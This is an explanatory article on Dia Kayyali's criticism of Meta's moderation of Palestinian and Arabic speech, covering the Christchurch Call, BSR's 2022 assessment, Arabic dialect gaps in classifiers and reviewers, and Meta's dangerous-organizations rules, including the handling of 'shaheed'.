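# Dia Kayyali on the moderation of Palestinian and Arabic content during the Israel–Gaza conflicts

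## Who is Dia Kayyali, and what do they argue?

Dia Kayyali (they/them) is a technology and human rights consultant who writes about how social media companies' rules affect people in conflict zones. They argue that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, wrongly removes Palestinian and Arabic speech, while platforms leave up hate speech and incitement about the same conflict. The dispute is mostly about two periods. The first was May 2021, when Israeli authorities' plans to take over Palestinian homes in Sheikh Jarrah, a neighborhood of occupied East Jerusalem, set off protests and violence. According to Human Rights Watch, the plans also led to censorship of pro-Palestinian posts on Facebook and Instagram. The second began on October 7, 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel and Israel went to war in Gaza.

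### How moderation works and how it fails

Content moderation means a platform's decisions to remove, hide, label or limit posts and accounts under its rules. Users report some posts that may break the rules, and software finds others before any user reports them (proactive detection). The software is usually a classifier, a machine-learning model that scores how likely a post is to break a given rule. The company sets a confidence threshold, the score above which it acts on a post automatically.

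Wherever the company sets the threshold, it will make two kinds of mistakes. Over-enforcement is removing or restricting content that doesn't break the rules, or penalizing content more heavily than the rules provide. Under-enforcement is leaving up content that breaks the rules. In a hypothetical example, users upload 1,000 videos from a war, and 50 of them break a rule against gore. With a high threshold, the software removes 40 videos, 4 of them wrongly, and misses 14 violations. With a lower threshold, it might remove 100 videos, 54 of them wrongly, and miss only 4 violations. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, but a better classifier could reduce both.

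A removal can also lead to a strike, a penalty recorded against the account that can reduce its reach or suspend its features. A mistaken removal may therefore affect the user's later posts as well.

A video from Gaza shows how over-enforcement happens. During Israel's ground offensive, an Instagram user posted footage of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa hospital, with a caption condemning the attack. The Oversight Board (2024), which Meta created and funds to review its moderation decisions, found that Meta's automated systems had removed the post under the rule on violent and graphic content. Meta automatically rejected the user's appeal because its classifiers showed "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rule. Meta said only after the Board took up the case that it could not tell for certain whether the video showed internal organs. It still called the post borderline,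 but conceded that even visible organs would have called for a warning screen rather than removal, since the user had shared the video to raise awareness. The classifiers' high confidence was therefore an unreliable basis for judging the video, and the automated process gave no weight to the user's purpose.

The standard example of under-enforcement is the attack of March 15, 2019, when a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the attack on Facebook. Such failures push governments to demand faster and more automatic removal. Much of Kayyali's work concerns how these demands affect videos posted by everyone else.

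### From surveillance to deleted evidence

Kayyali studied cultural anthropology and then law, and came to technology through surveillance. According to openDemocracy's short author profile, *Dia Kayyali*, they are Syrian-American, and the experiences of Arab and Muslim Americans after 9/11 drew them to surveillance issues. At the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group in San Francisco, they worked on police surveillance and on guides to help people protect themselves from it, and coordinated campaigns to limit surveillance in American cities and nationally.

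Kayyali next managed the technology and advocacy program at WITNESS, an organization that helps people use video to defend human rights. The problem they faced there was that footage people wanted the world to see kept disappearing. In 2020, commenting on YouTube's treatment of Palestinian videos, Kayyali granted that computers may be efficient at detecting violence, but argued that they are bad at telling whether a violent video is propaganda for the Islamic State or "vital evidence of human rights violations". A militant group and a witness may both upload video of a killing, and the difference is who filmed it and why, much of which the video doesn't show. Kayyali called YouTube's policy a "double-edged sword" that catches essential human rights material along with the propaganda.

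This argument rests on the experience of people who handle such footage, and Kayyali gave no error rate. Some evidence of the scale comes from Syria. The Syrian journalist Hadi al-Khatib, who collected 1.5 million videos of abuses in the country's war, reported that more than 200,000 of the videos he had uploaded to YouTube disappeared in 2018, which he estimated was a tenth of them. That figure supports the claim that platforms delete documentation in bulk. It does not show how many of the removals were classifier errors, since some of the videos may well have broken YouTube's written rules on graphic violence.

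Kayyali then worked at Mnemonic, which archives online evidence of abuses, as Associate Director for Advocacy and as Policy Director. The digital culture conference re:publica describes Mnemonic as the umbrella organization for the Syrian, Yemeni and Sudanese Archives. Mnemonic signed ARTICLE 19's *Sheikh Jarrah*, a joint statement on the events of 2021, alongside the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, Access Now, EFF and others. The signatories asked platforms to resist government and court orders that breach international standards on free expression. They also wanted detailed figures on requests from Israel's Cyber Unit, the state office that asks platforms to take content down: the number of complaints, the kind of content they concerned, and what the companies removed or restored. These demands fit with what Kayyali has written since, but they come from a coalition that included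 Kayyali's employer and are not Kayyali's own words.

Kayyali has also worked as a Senior Case and Policy Officer at the Oversight Board, which makes binding decisions on whether Meta must leave up or remove particular posts. The Board also issues policy recommendations that Meta must answer publicly but need not adopt. According to the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. Kayyali draws on this experience when writing about Meta, and it gives them a better idea than most critics have of how a disputed post is reviewed. It does not make them neutral, and most of their career has been in advocacy.

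In January 2025 the online magazine Tech Policy Press named Kayyali one of its nine reporting fellows for the year. *Tech Policy Press Names New Editors and 2025 Reporting Fellows* (Hendrix, Lennett and Iyer, 2025) described Kayyali's focus as the real-life impact of decisions by lawmakers and technology companies, particularly in "global majority" countries, a term for those outside Europe and North America. Kayyali had already set out their case on Gaza in an article for the same magazine. Understanding that case requires knowing the agreement it is based on.

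### The Christchurch Call

New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call on May 15, 2019, two months after the mosque attacks. The Call is a set of voluntary commitments to eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online. Seventeen governments supported it at the start. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Eight companies, 17 govts support Christchurch Call* lists Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter among the first companies. By May 2024 the community had grown to 56 governments and 19 online service providers, according to Scoop's *Joint Statement Of Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron*, in which Luxon and Macron handed its coordination to a new foundation in Wellington.

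The Christchurch Call includes commitments to remove content and to protect human rights, which can conflict. Companies promised measures against terrorist and violent extremist content, including upload prevention and "immediate and permanent removal". They also promised to share databases of hashes, the digital fingerprints that software uses to recognize known files. At the same time, they agreed to enforce their rules consistently with human rights, give users an efficient way to contest removals, and report regularly on what they take down. Governments promised to enforce their own laws against such content in line with international human rights law, and to counter the causes of extremism through education and by fighting inequality. The text does not define "terrorist" or "violent extremist", so each signatory can use its own definitions.

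The human rights groups EFF, the Syrian Archive and WITNESS responded to the Call with a joint white paper, "Caught in the Net". According to EFF's announcement, the paper examines how platforms' rules on extremist speech affect human rights defenders. EFF found several important ideas in the Call but also measures that would harm free expression. WITNESS (2019) raised a more specific concern about the governments that signed. Some had called political opponents or human rights defenders terrorists, so their promise to remove terrorist content could extend to what those people post.

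Civil society nevertheless got a role in the Christchurch Call. In September 2019 Kayyali, Anjum Rahman of the Islamic Women's Council of New Zealand and Deborah Brown of the Association for Progressive Communications spoke for the Call's advisory body at a leaders' dialogue at the United Nations. That body became the Christchurch Call Advisory Network, which now has more than 50 members. It advises governments and companies on how to carry out the Call's commitments without restricting free expression. Its members work on digital rights, counter-radicalization and victim support, among other fields, according to the University of Sussex's *Dr Suraj Lakhani appointed to the Christchurch Call Advisory Network*. Kayyali was a founding co-chair for two years and later sat on the network's core committee. They were still co-chair when Lawfare interviewed them in 2021 about what the Call had achieved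 in its first two years.

### The article of October 7, 2024

On the first anniversary of the Hamas attack, Kayyali (2024) published *Christchurch Call Signatories Must Live Up To Their Commitments to Human Rights*, which charged that companies among the signatories had "helped automate the silencing and mass killing of Palestinians". A note at the top explains that Kayyali wrote in a personal capacity and not for the Christchurch Call Advisory Network, which had issued its own statement a few days before. In that statement, members criticized conduct by the warring parties, governments and technology companies as "inconsistent with the commitments of the Christchurch Call" and asked signatories to take a stand against it. CPN-PREV, a Canadian member organization that works on preventing extremist violence, quoted both in a notice, *Christchurch Call Advisory Network’s Public Statement Marking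 One Year of War* (2024). It called Kayyali's article enlightening and presented it as a personal statement.

Kayyali starts by pointing out that Israel, Hamas, Hezbollah and Lebanon are not parties to the Call, so none of them can have broken it. The United States is a party, as are Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and many of the countries that host their offices. All of these promised to respect human rights and, in their business activities, to avoid "directly or indirectly contributing to adverse human rights impacts". Almost all of the article's argument depends on that clause, which Kayyali reads as a promise about everything these companies do. A signatory could reply that the Call concerns terrorist content and that the clause governs only how signatories remove it. The words "business activities" support Kayyali's reading, though their context supports the narrower one. Kayyali concedes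 that the Call does not cover state-sponsored terrorism or state-sponsored misinformation.

Kayyali also argues that Meta moderates Palestinian and Arabic content badly. As evidence, they cite long-standing criticism from civil society, leaked documents in which Meta's own employees complained, a public letter to Mark Zuckerberg that some employees signed by name, and a due diligence exercise by a "neutral third-party". The last is an assessment that Meta commissioned from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR). According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Disrupting Journalism*, it found over-enforcement of Arabic content and under-enforcement of Hebrew content. The assessment is the strongest of the four, since an outside firm hired by Meta has less reason to exaggerate Meta's faults than a campaign group or an angry employee. However, it covers May 2021, and Kayyali is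 writing about 2024. Kayyali gives no number of wrongly removed posts and no error rate for what they call "mass censorship".

They also don't settle on a cause, writing that improper removals may come from "underinvestment in Arabic language moderation resources or anti-Palestinian bias". If the cause is underinvestment, Meta could fix much of the problem by spending more on reviewers and training data, but more reviewers would do little about bias if it is in the rules they apply.

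Kayyali argues that wrongful removals matter beyond the users who suffer them because posts by ordinary people have become an important source of evidence in international justice. This builds on their older argument about deleted footage. They cite South Africa's genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice, the same court's finding that Israel's occupation of Gaza and the West Bank is unlawful, and the arrest warrants that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had sought for Hamas leaders and for Israel's prime minister and defense minister. These proceedings show that there are courts that could use such evidence, but Kayyali offers no case from Gaza in which a court lost evidence because Meta deleted a post. The link between deletions and lost evidence is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one for someone who has worked at an archive built to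 rescue such material.

Kayyali's complaint is that companies remove the wrong things, and they do not call for less moderation overall. They write that since October 2023 platforms have hosted hate speech and disinformation aimed at all parties to the war, and have often let antisemitic and Islamophobic content flourish. They also say that content inciting violence on the ground, particularly in the West Bank, stayed up even after civil society groups had reported it. This is a serious charge, but the article describes no particular post. Kayyali adds that Google News shows posts from X, some of them inflammatory, from sources including the Israeli military and the Iranian government, even though X had left the board of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body through which companies coordinate against terrorist content. They acknowledge that members of the Advisory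 Network disagree about how much content must be removed to fight terrorism.

The article then turns from moderation to military technology, where the accusations are more serious and the evidence is more mixed. Google and Amazon hold Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government and military. In 2021, employees of both companies called for an end to it in an anonymous statement. Kayyali cites a report in Time that Google had since contracted directly with Israel's Ministry of Defense, and one in Wired that gathered public documents on the project's importance to the military. Kayyali says Microsoft has also supplied cloud storage and artificial intelligence services. Documents support the claims about supply contracts, but the suggestion that WhatsApp data may feed Lavender, an AI system that generates targets for assassination, is much less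 certain. Kayyali attributes it to unnamed reports and notes that a WhatsApp spokesperson denied it. Their opening charge, that signatories helped to automate mass killing, depends far more on the claims about military technology than on those about content moderation, so a reader can accept what Kayyali says about removed posts without accepting that charge.

From these premises, Kayyali argues on principle that companies must not aid the killing of civilians or violate people's rights to free expression and freedom from discrimination. They base this on the Call and on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a standard under which companies should avoid contributing to abuses and address those they are involved in. Kayyali also argues that states must ensure that companies domiciled within their borders do not contribute to violations of humanitarian and human rights law,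 and that this duty is heavier in wartime. This is a broad legal claim that goes well beyond the Call, and Kayyali cites no treaty or judgment for it. They also want more transparency, so that the public need not depend on whistleblowers to learn what companies are doing. Kayyali does not itemize reforms, but ends by demanding that signatories "truly live up to their commitments" and that the violence stop.

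The Call gives nobody the power to make them do so. The Advisory Network once tried to measure compliance by surveying signatories and writing evaluation reports on member states. The Internet Governance Project, a Georgia Tech research group that belonged to the Network, described what happened next in *Withdrawal from Christchurch Call Advisory Network* (2023). Governments objected to the finished reports, and the Network heard that some countries would refuse to deal with it in future if it published them. A majority of members voted to keep the reports private. The Internet Governance Project resigned over this in November 2023, eleven months before Kayyali's article.

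## Why was Arabic content over-enforced in May 2021, and has Meta closed the language gap?

In mid-April 2021, Palestinians began protesting against planned evictions in Sheikh Jarrah. On May 7 Israeli police entered the Al-Aqsa Mosque during prayers, and within days the clashes had become a war. Hamas fired rockets indiscriminately into Israel, and Israel bombed Gaza for eleven days, until the two sides agreed to a ceasefire on May 20. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025) quotes Washington Post figures that the bombing killed 254 Palestinians, including 66 children, and that 12 people died in Israel, including two children.

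Palestinians livestreamed the confrontations and posted pictures of the destruction, and many complained that their posts disappeared or reached hardly anyone. 7amleh recorded some 500 violations of Palestinians' digital rights, and more than 170 Facebook employees asked the company to address perceived bias. Campaigners gave the Facebook app one-star reviews until its rating in Google's store fell from 4.0 to 2.3. Some users wrote Arabic in its ancient, dotless form, which Facebook's software couldn't read.

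Meta blamed technical faults for some of this. On May 5 and 6 a glitch had stopped Instagram users everywhere from posting stories that contained reshared posts, and on May 12 the company said it had blocked the #AlAqsa hashtag in error. BSR later accepted the glitch as one possible reason why posts had lost reach. But a worldwide fault in Instagram stories can't explain why Facebook deleted posts for breaking its rules. Meta had also deliberately lowered the visibility of everything that users in Israel and Palestine reshared repeatedly, to reduce the risk of violence.

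### What BSR examined and found

In September 2021, in a case about a shared Al Jazeera post, the Oversight Board recommended that an independent body examine whether Facebook had moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned BSR that month, although Meta (2022) noted that planning had begun before the recommendation. Meta asked for "rapid" due diligence rather than a full human rights impact assessment so the work could start quickly.

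BSR interviewed Meta's staff and affected people in Israel, Palestine and elsewhere. It also analyzed Arabic and Hebrew moderation cases from Israel and Palestine, compared decisions by software and by human reviewers, and looked at individual removals and account restrictions. Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen (2022) published the results for BSR in *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine*, a year after the review was commissioned.

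BSR found that Arabic content had more over-enforcement per user than Hebrew content, and much higher rates of proactive detection. Under-enforcement was worse in Hebrew, largely because Meta had no working Hebrew classifier and had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. Meta made both kinds of error in both languages, as it also wrongly removed posts by Israelis and left up incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas.

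BSR published no numbers with these findings. It saw internal data that outsiders can't get, but judged the data not good enough to publish and warned readers not to treat the assessment as an audit. Nobody knew how much of the Arabic or Hebrew content from the area broke the rules. Suppose there are 1,000 speakers of each language, and Meta removes 100 Arabic posts, 20 of them wrongly, and 20 Hebrew posts, 4 of them wrongly. Arabic speakers then suffer five times as many wrongful removals per person, even though a fifth of removals are wrong in both languages. BSR's finding therefore shows that Arabic speakers bore more of the mistakes, but not that decisions on Arabic posts were less accurate, though BSR thought they might have been.

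Magdy and colleagues tried to measure the accuracy of Facebook's removals from outside the company. Starting on May 23, 2021, they asked Arab users to submit posts that Facebook had deleted, and kept 448 of them. Ten Arab annotators judged each post against a translated summary of Facebook's rules, without knowing that Facebook had removed it. In 59.4% of the judgments, the annotator found no violation. At least seven of the ten found no violation in 53% of the posts, and at least seven found a violation in 33%.

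This is not a reliable measure of Facebook's error rate, because the team recruited volunteers through one researcher's Facebook account and only 4% of the responses came from Palestine. In addition, 41% of the posts concerned the Palestinian resistance, including Hamas and its leaders. None of the ten annotators wanted to remove one of these posts, a prayer for Hamas founder Ahmed Yassin. Meta bans praise of Hamas, so many of these disagreements may be about the rule itself rather than how well Meta applied it.

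BSR concluded that Meta's bias was "unintentional", the word its critics disputed most. BSR called bias intentional when people deliberately treat groups differently, and unintentional when policies that look neutral, or that the law requires, affect some people more than others. It found no racial, ethnic or religious animus in the teams that govern content, and no evidence that Meta had written or applied a policy to harm a particular group. Access Now, a digital rights organization, replied that campaigners had been telling Meta about the problem for years and that Meta's negligence therefore "cannot be unintentional".

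BSR and Access Now were answering different questions, since BSR asked what Meta intended and Access Now asked what Meta knew. A company can knowingly leave in place a system that hurts one group more than another without wanting that result. Access Now has a good case that Meta knew, because 7amleh had documented some of the same problems for years, according to a joint statement that Human Rights Watch (2022) published. BSR found no sign of intent, but it relied on interviews with Meta's staff and data that Meta supplied, which would be unlikely to reveal a hidden motive. Access Now also faulted BSR for not examining Meta's dealings with Israel's Cyber Unit, and said Meta granted 90% of the unit's requests.

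### How the mistakes built on one another

The imbalance began with detection. In May 2021 Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, so it searched for violations automatically in Arabic and relied largely on user reports in Hebrew. This alone would have led to more wrongful removals in Arabic, even with a fairly accurate classifier. BSR also attributed part of the gap in proactive detection to Meta's rules on terrorist organizations, which incorporate US legal obligations.

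The Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for some Arabic speakers than for others. Arabic speakers learn Modern Standard Arabic at school and read it in the news, but on social media they mostly write in regional dialects. BSR thought the classifier was likely to be less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, a Levantine dialect, because the dialect is less common and the human reviewers who produced the training data didn't know it well. BSR suggested that Meta investigate this as a possible cause of the over-enforcement, but didn't report testing it.

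Research by Meta's own staff supports this explanation. In *Towards Responsible Natural Language Annotation for the Varieties of Arabic*, Bergman and Diab (2022) compared hate speech labels by annotators living in Morocco with labels by experts from each of ten Arab countries, using about 3,000 Facebook posts per country. The Moroccan group was most accurate on Moroccan posts, at 87%, and judged posts from almost every other country more strictly. The researchers suggested that the annotators either misunderstood other dialects or gave outsiders less benefit of the doubt. The sample included posts from Syria and Lebanon but none from Palestine.

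One of their examples is a phrase that means "may you have good health" in Levantine Arabic but "go to hell" in Moroccan Arabic. If a Moroccan reviewer labels the phrase as abuse, a classifier trained on that label may flag it when Palestinians use it politely. Checking the classifier against labels from the same reviewers wouldn't reveal the error, since its output would match their labels.

The problem is common in Arabic datasets. In *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*, Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024) studied 15 datasets whose creators had assigned texts to annotators without matching dialects. They scored each sentence from 0 for standard Arabic to 1 for strongly dialectal. Agreement between annotators fell markedly as dialect increased in 8 of the 12 cases that didn't involve identifying the dialect itself. Even when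 annotators agreed, they weren't necessarily accurate, because they sometimes all picked the same label after recognizing a single insult in a sentence they may not have fully understood.

Even data labeled "Levantine" may not suit Palestinian posts. *Navigating Dialectal Bias and Ethical Complexities in Levantine Arabic Hate Speech Detection* (Haj Ahmed, Yew and colleagues, 2024) reports that the main public dataset of Levantine hate speech came from searches for Lebanese politicians and events. One politician, Gebran Bassil, appears in it more than 1,000 times. *Za'ran* ("thugs") is a strong insult in Lebanon but a weaker one in Syria, while *shabbiha*, the name for pro-regime militias, is loaded in Syria but may mean little to a Lebanese reader. A classifier trained on Lebanese posts could therefore flag harmless speech elsewhere and miss real abuse. The argument is largely conceptual,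 since Haj Ahmed and colleagues didn't test a Lebanese-trained classifier on Palestinian posts.

Human review might have caught some of these errors, but BSR suspected that Meta often sent Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. Hebrew posts were easier to review because the language is more standardized and most of its speakers live in Israel, so a reviewer who knew Hebrew usually knew the context too. Meta also had too few reviewers for both languages in May 2021, as caseloads rose to as much as ten times their usual level on peak days.

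Strikes then prolonged the effects of Meta's mistakes, since they could make an account harder to find or push its later posts down in people's feeds. Strikes under the Dangerous Organizations and Individuals (DOI) policy, Meta's rules on speech about groups and people it has designated, carried heavier penalties. Meta told users when it made their accounts harder to search for, but not when it reduced the visibility of their posts. A successful appeal removed the strike, but users who didn't appeal kept it even if Meta had been wrong. Appeals seem to have helped few people in Magdy and colleagues' sample, where 67% appealed and only 16 respondents got the restriction lifted.

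### What equitable language resourcing would require

Language resourcing means the reviewers, dialect knowledge, training data and quality checks that a platform provides for a language. Kayyali names underinvestment in Arabic as one possible cause of wrongful removals, and most of the failures above fit that explanation. It would make more sense to aim for similar rates of wrongful removals and missed violations across languages and dialects than for equal Arabic and Hebrew budgets, since the two languages need different things.

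Bergman and Diab recommend testing reviewers on the dialect and the local context, because many Arabic speakers overestimate how well they understand other dialects and most ready-made tests cover only Modern Standard Arabic. Living in the right country may not be enough. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) first recruited annotators by residence alone, and some annotators' labels differed markedly from everyone else's. The researchers then required annotators to have been born in the country, to live there and to hold its nationality.

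Native speakers of a particular dialect are often scarce. Keleg and colleagues propose sending them only strongly dialectal posts, since most Arabic speakers can handle text close to the standard language. Software is also better at identifying the dialect of these posts. Reviewers would still need a way to forward posts that reach them by mistake, and the platform would need people on standby for a crisis like that of May 2021.

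New training data needn't be enormous to improve detection. Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026), in *ALTO*, worked with civil society groups in Jordan, Kenya and Francophone West Africa to better detect online gender-based abuse. They collected 8,710 items in Levantine Arabic and had native-speaking women label 954 of them after training to cope with traumatic material. Existing models missed much of the abuse in the three languages studied, and further training on the new data improved detection. This is encouraging, but gender-based abuse is a different problem from incitement in a war. The Arabic annotators also often disagreed, even about whether a post concerned gender.

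More powerful models don't remove the need for this work. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, on YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Its overall score for detecting sexism was close to those of smaller models that the researchers had trained for the task, but it flagged too much, including religious advice about modest dress, while the smaller models missed implicit sexism. A platform that looked only at the overall score wouldn't know whether it was silencing people or leaving abuse up. It would have to count wrongful removals and missed violations separately, in each dialect.

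All this costs money, and there is no natural point to stop dividing Arabic into smaller groups. Even within Palestinian Arabic, the word for "cup" differs between Jerusalem and Gaza. Bergman and Diab advise developers who can't afford good labels for every variety to cover fewer varieties instead of accepting bad labels. A platform following this advice would not let a classifier automatically remove posts in a dialect until the classifier had passed a test on that dialect.

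### What Meta did with the 21 recommendations

BSR made 21 recommendations, several about language. It asked Meta to work out how many Arabic and Hebrew reviewers it needed on standby, send Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect, consider a dialect-specific Arabic classifier, and keep working on Hebrew classifiers. In its first response, in September 2022, Meta committed to implementing 10 of the 21 in full and 4 in part, said it would assess the feasibility of 6, and rejected 1, a proposal to fund research into how counterterrorism law should apply to social media. Meta added that its response was not an admission or acceptance of BSR's findings.

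In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 recommendations as "fully implemented", 1 as in progress and 4 as needing no further action. A year earlier, Meta (2024) had counted 10 as implemented. Only two of the six additions were new work. Meta reclassified the other four, which it said it had already completed by September 2022. "Fully implemented" is also generous, because Meta defines a recommendation as complete when it has carried out its own commitment "in full or partial" form, and some of those commitments were partial from the start.

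In 2022 Meta announced that it had launched a Hebrew classifier, but warned that classifiers are harder to maintain in less widely spoken languages because they need large amounts of data. In September 2023 Meta (2023) marked the recommendation complete, and 7amleh (2023) welcomed the classifier while urging Meta to implement the remaining recommendations. The war in Gaza began within weeks. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had admitted internally that it wasn't using the classifier on Instagram comments because it lacked data. 7amleh's director, Nadim Nashif, now called the classifier "very ineffective" and said his organization had received hundreds of reports of incitement in Hebrew that was still online.

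Meta did have a Hebrew classifier, as it claimed. But BSR had asked for *functioning* classifiers, and this one wasn't functioning in a place where people were posting a great deal about the war. Outsiders learned this only because a newspaper obtained the information.

A later leak complicates the idea that Meta simply neglects Arabic. The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) reported that Meta had experts recheck moderation decisions to score their accuracy in Arabic, English, Spanish and Thai, but that the documents called scoring "unfeasible" for some Hebrew decisions. Meta replied that it had several other ways to measure accuracy in Hebrew, including checks by Hebrew-speaking reviewers. The former employee who supplied the documents thought the difference could lead to over-enforcement in Arabic. That doesn't follow,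 since rechecking Arabic decisions should uncover wrongful removals as well as missed violations, provided that the experts know the dialect. The leak better supports the conclusion that Meta had no systematic measure of how many violations it missed in Hebrew.

Meta was slow to address Arabic dialects but eventually reported a real change. In November 2024, more than two years after BSR's report and thirteen months into the war, it launched a system that sends posts to reviewers by dialect. A review of two years of data had convinced Meta that this would make decisions on the most serious content more precise. It wrote that it "expect[s]" the system to reduce errors, but gave no figures from the first months of use. Meta marked the proposal for a dialect-specific classifier complete after deciding on a more modest step, adding software that recognizes which dialect a post is in. Recognizing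 Palestinian Arabic helps with routing, but it doesn't by itself improve how a hostile-speech classifier handles the dialect.

Meta dropped two other recommendations in the final update. It put aside giving users more specific reasons for strikes in favor of "higher priority workstreams". It also cited limited resources for not tracking how common attacks on particular groups are, including antisemitic and Islamophobic posts. The only recommendation still in progress is to publish how many requests Meta receives from governments, including Israel's, to remove posts that are legal but may break Meta's rules.

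Outsiders can't confirm most of what Meta reports about language, though they can confirm some of its other changes, such as revisions to its published rules. Meta has not published the number of reviewers for each dialect, the share of Palestinian posts that reach a suitable reviewer, or the results of its accuracy checks in Arabic. Researchers can collect deleted posts from volunteers, but only Meta can draw a random sample of everything it removed or left up.

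In a joint letter in October 2024, ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), 12 organizations asked Meta for some of the missing figures. They acknowledged that Meta had made important improvements, but wanted to know the Hebrew classifier's precision (the share of flagged posts that break the rules) and recall (the share of violations it finds). They also asked for regular, full human rights impact assessments, with additional due diligence reports after crises. Meta's final update, fourteen months later, gave no error rate for either language.

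## How do rules on dangerous organizations catch lawful Palestinian speech?

Better reviewers and classifiers would help with posts that Meta misreads, but not with posts that it reads correctly and removes because its rules forbid them. If a Palestinian praises Hamas for repairing a hospital, a reviewer with perfect Arabic may still have to take the post down. This isn't strictly over-enforcement, because the post does break a rule. Kayyali names underinvestment as one possible cause of improper removals, but it can't explain this kind of removal.

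### How the DOI policy works

Meta designates people, organizations and networks as dangerous, mainly because of their ties to violence. It bans them from its platforms and restricts what everyone else may say about them. Its current policy, *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals*, divides them into two tiers. Tier 1 covers groups that organize or advocate violence against civilians, hate groups and major criminal organizations. It includes those the US government lists as Foreign Terrorist Organizations or Specially Designated Global Terrorists, such as Hamas. Tier 2 covers armed groups that fight soldiers without deliberately targeting civilians, and groups that prepare or advocate future violence. Meta can also designate an event, as it did the October 7 attacks.

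Meta bars users from glorifying, supporting or representing a Tier 1 group. Glorifying means justifying the group's violence, celebrating that violence as an achievement, or expressing a wish to join. Support includes sending money or recruits and passing on the group's official statements without comment. Representing a group means claiming to belong to it or running a page on its behalf. Users may report on designated groups, discuss them neutrally, condemn them, and discuss their members' human rights. But they must make their purpose clear, and if it is ambiguous, Meta writes, "we default to removing content". Someone in Gaza who shares a Hamas ceasefire statement without a caption could therefore lose the post, even if they only wanted to inform their neighbors.

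Until December 29, 2023, the rule prohibited "praise", which included "speaking positively about" a Tier 1 group. After hearing that this definition covered too much, Meta replaced it with "glorification", which is narrower because it concerns violence and hate. Meta also reduced three tiers to two and stopped giving strikes for unclear references to designated events and ideologies. For Tier 1, however, it may still remove "positive references that do not glorify the designated entity's violence or hate" if the user's intent is unclear. Meta might therefore remove the compliment about the hospital even if it doesn't count as glorification.

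### Why the policy weighs heavily on Palestinians

When Israel went to war in Gaza in 2023, Hamas had governed the territory for more than 15 years. Most people can post approvingly about the party that governs them, but BSR noted that Meta's policy on dangerous organizations had no exception for praising a designated group as a government. Some Palestinian political candidates also had ties to designated organizations. Palestinians were therefore more likely to break the rule through ordinary political speech. Violations also carried heavier strikes, so Palestinians faced harsher penalties whether Meta's decisions were correct or mistaken. BSR asked Meta to review whether to limit the policy to support and representation, which would have ended the ban on praise. Meta instead narrowed the ban to glorification.

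The policy can also affect literature. Ghassan Kanafani, a celebrated Palestinian novelist whom Israel assassinated in 1972, was a spokesperson for the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP), which both Meta and the United States designate. According to The Intercept's *Meta’s Israel Policy Chief Tried to Suppress Pro-Palestinian Instagram Posts*, Jordana Cutler, the policy chief, flagged a student group's reading list for review because it included authors associated with the PFLP and another militant group. A source told the outlet that Cutler had also sought the deletion of posts quoting Kanafani. Meta replied that a separate team decides whether flagged posts break the rules, and wouldn't say what happened to these posts. A student at Columbia University recalled that Meta had removed several posts quoting Kanafani, but the group had kept no record of them. The episode shows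 that a senior employee thought the policy could apply to a reading list, but not how often Meta agrees.

Meta doesn't publish its list of dangerous organizations. After obtaining a copy in 2021, The Intercept (2023) reported that the overwhelming majority of Tier 1 entries were Muslim, Arab or South Asian, while white American militant groups were overrepresented in the more lenient Tier 3. Meta later dropped its policy's category for violent conspiracy networks and narrowed its definition of militia-like groups. A lopsided list doesn't prove bias, since groups differ in how violent they are, and BSR traced much of the imbalance to governments' terrorist lists. But civil society groups told BSR that some violent Israeli extremist groups were missing. BSR didn't think the two sides needed equal numbers of entries, but warned that leaving out known Israeli groups might be discriminatory.

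### The #AlAqsa block

In May 2021, an employee of a Meta contractor mistakenly added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. The employee was updating the list with terms from the US Treasury Department, which included the name of the Al-Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. The brigade shares that name with the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. Posts with the hashtag disappeared from search results, regardless of their content, while people were using it to follow events at the mosque. Users reported the block on May 11, and Meta explained the error the next day.

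BSR blamed a lack of oversight and recommended that Meta's own staff approve contractors' additions to such lists, which would probably prevent a repeat. It's fair to call the block an accident, but it depended on a policy of taking names from a government list and searching for them in the posts of hundreds of millions of Arabic speakers, many of whom use the same words for other things.

### "Shaheed"

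The Arabic word *shaheed* is usually translated as "martyr", but it has several meanings. According to the Oversight Board, people use it for someone who died serving their country or a cause, or who was an unexpected victim of political violence or a natural disaster. In some Muslim communities it is a first name or surname, and many other languages have borrowed it. Some people also use it to honor men who died while murdering civilians.

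Meta let users call a child killed in an airstrike a "shaheed." But when the word referred to a designated person, Meta always counted it as praise, with no exception for news reporting or even condemnation. A newspaper could report a Hamas commander's death in Arabic, but it couldn't call him a "shaheed," as many of its readers would. Meta told the Board that "shaheed" probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. It also conceded that it might be removing a lot of speech that wasn't meant as praise.

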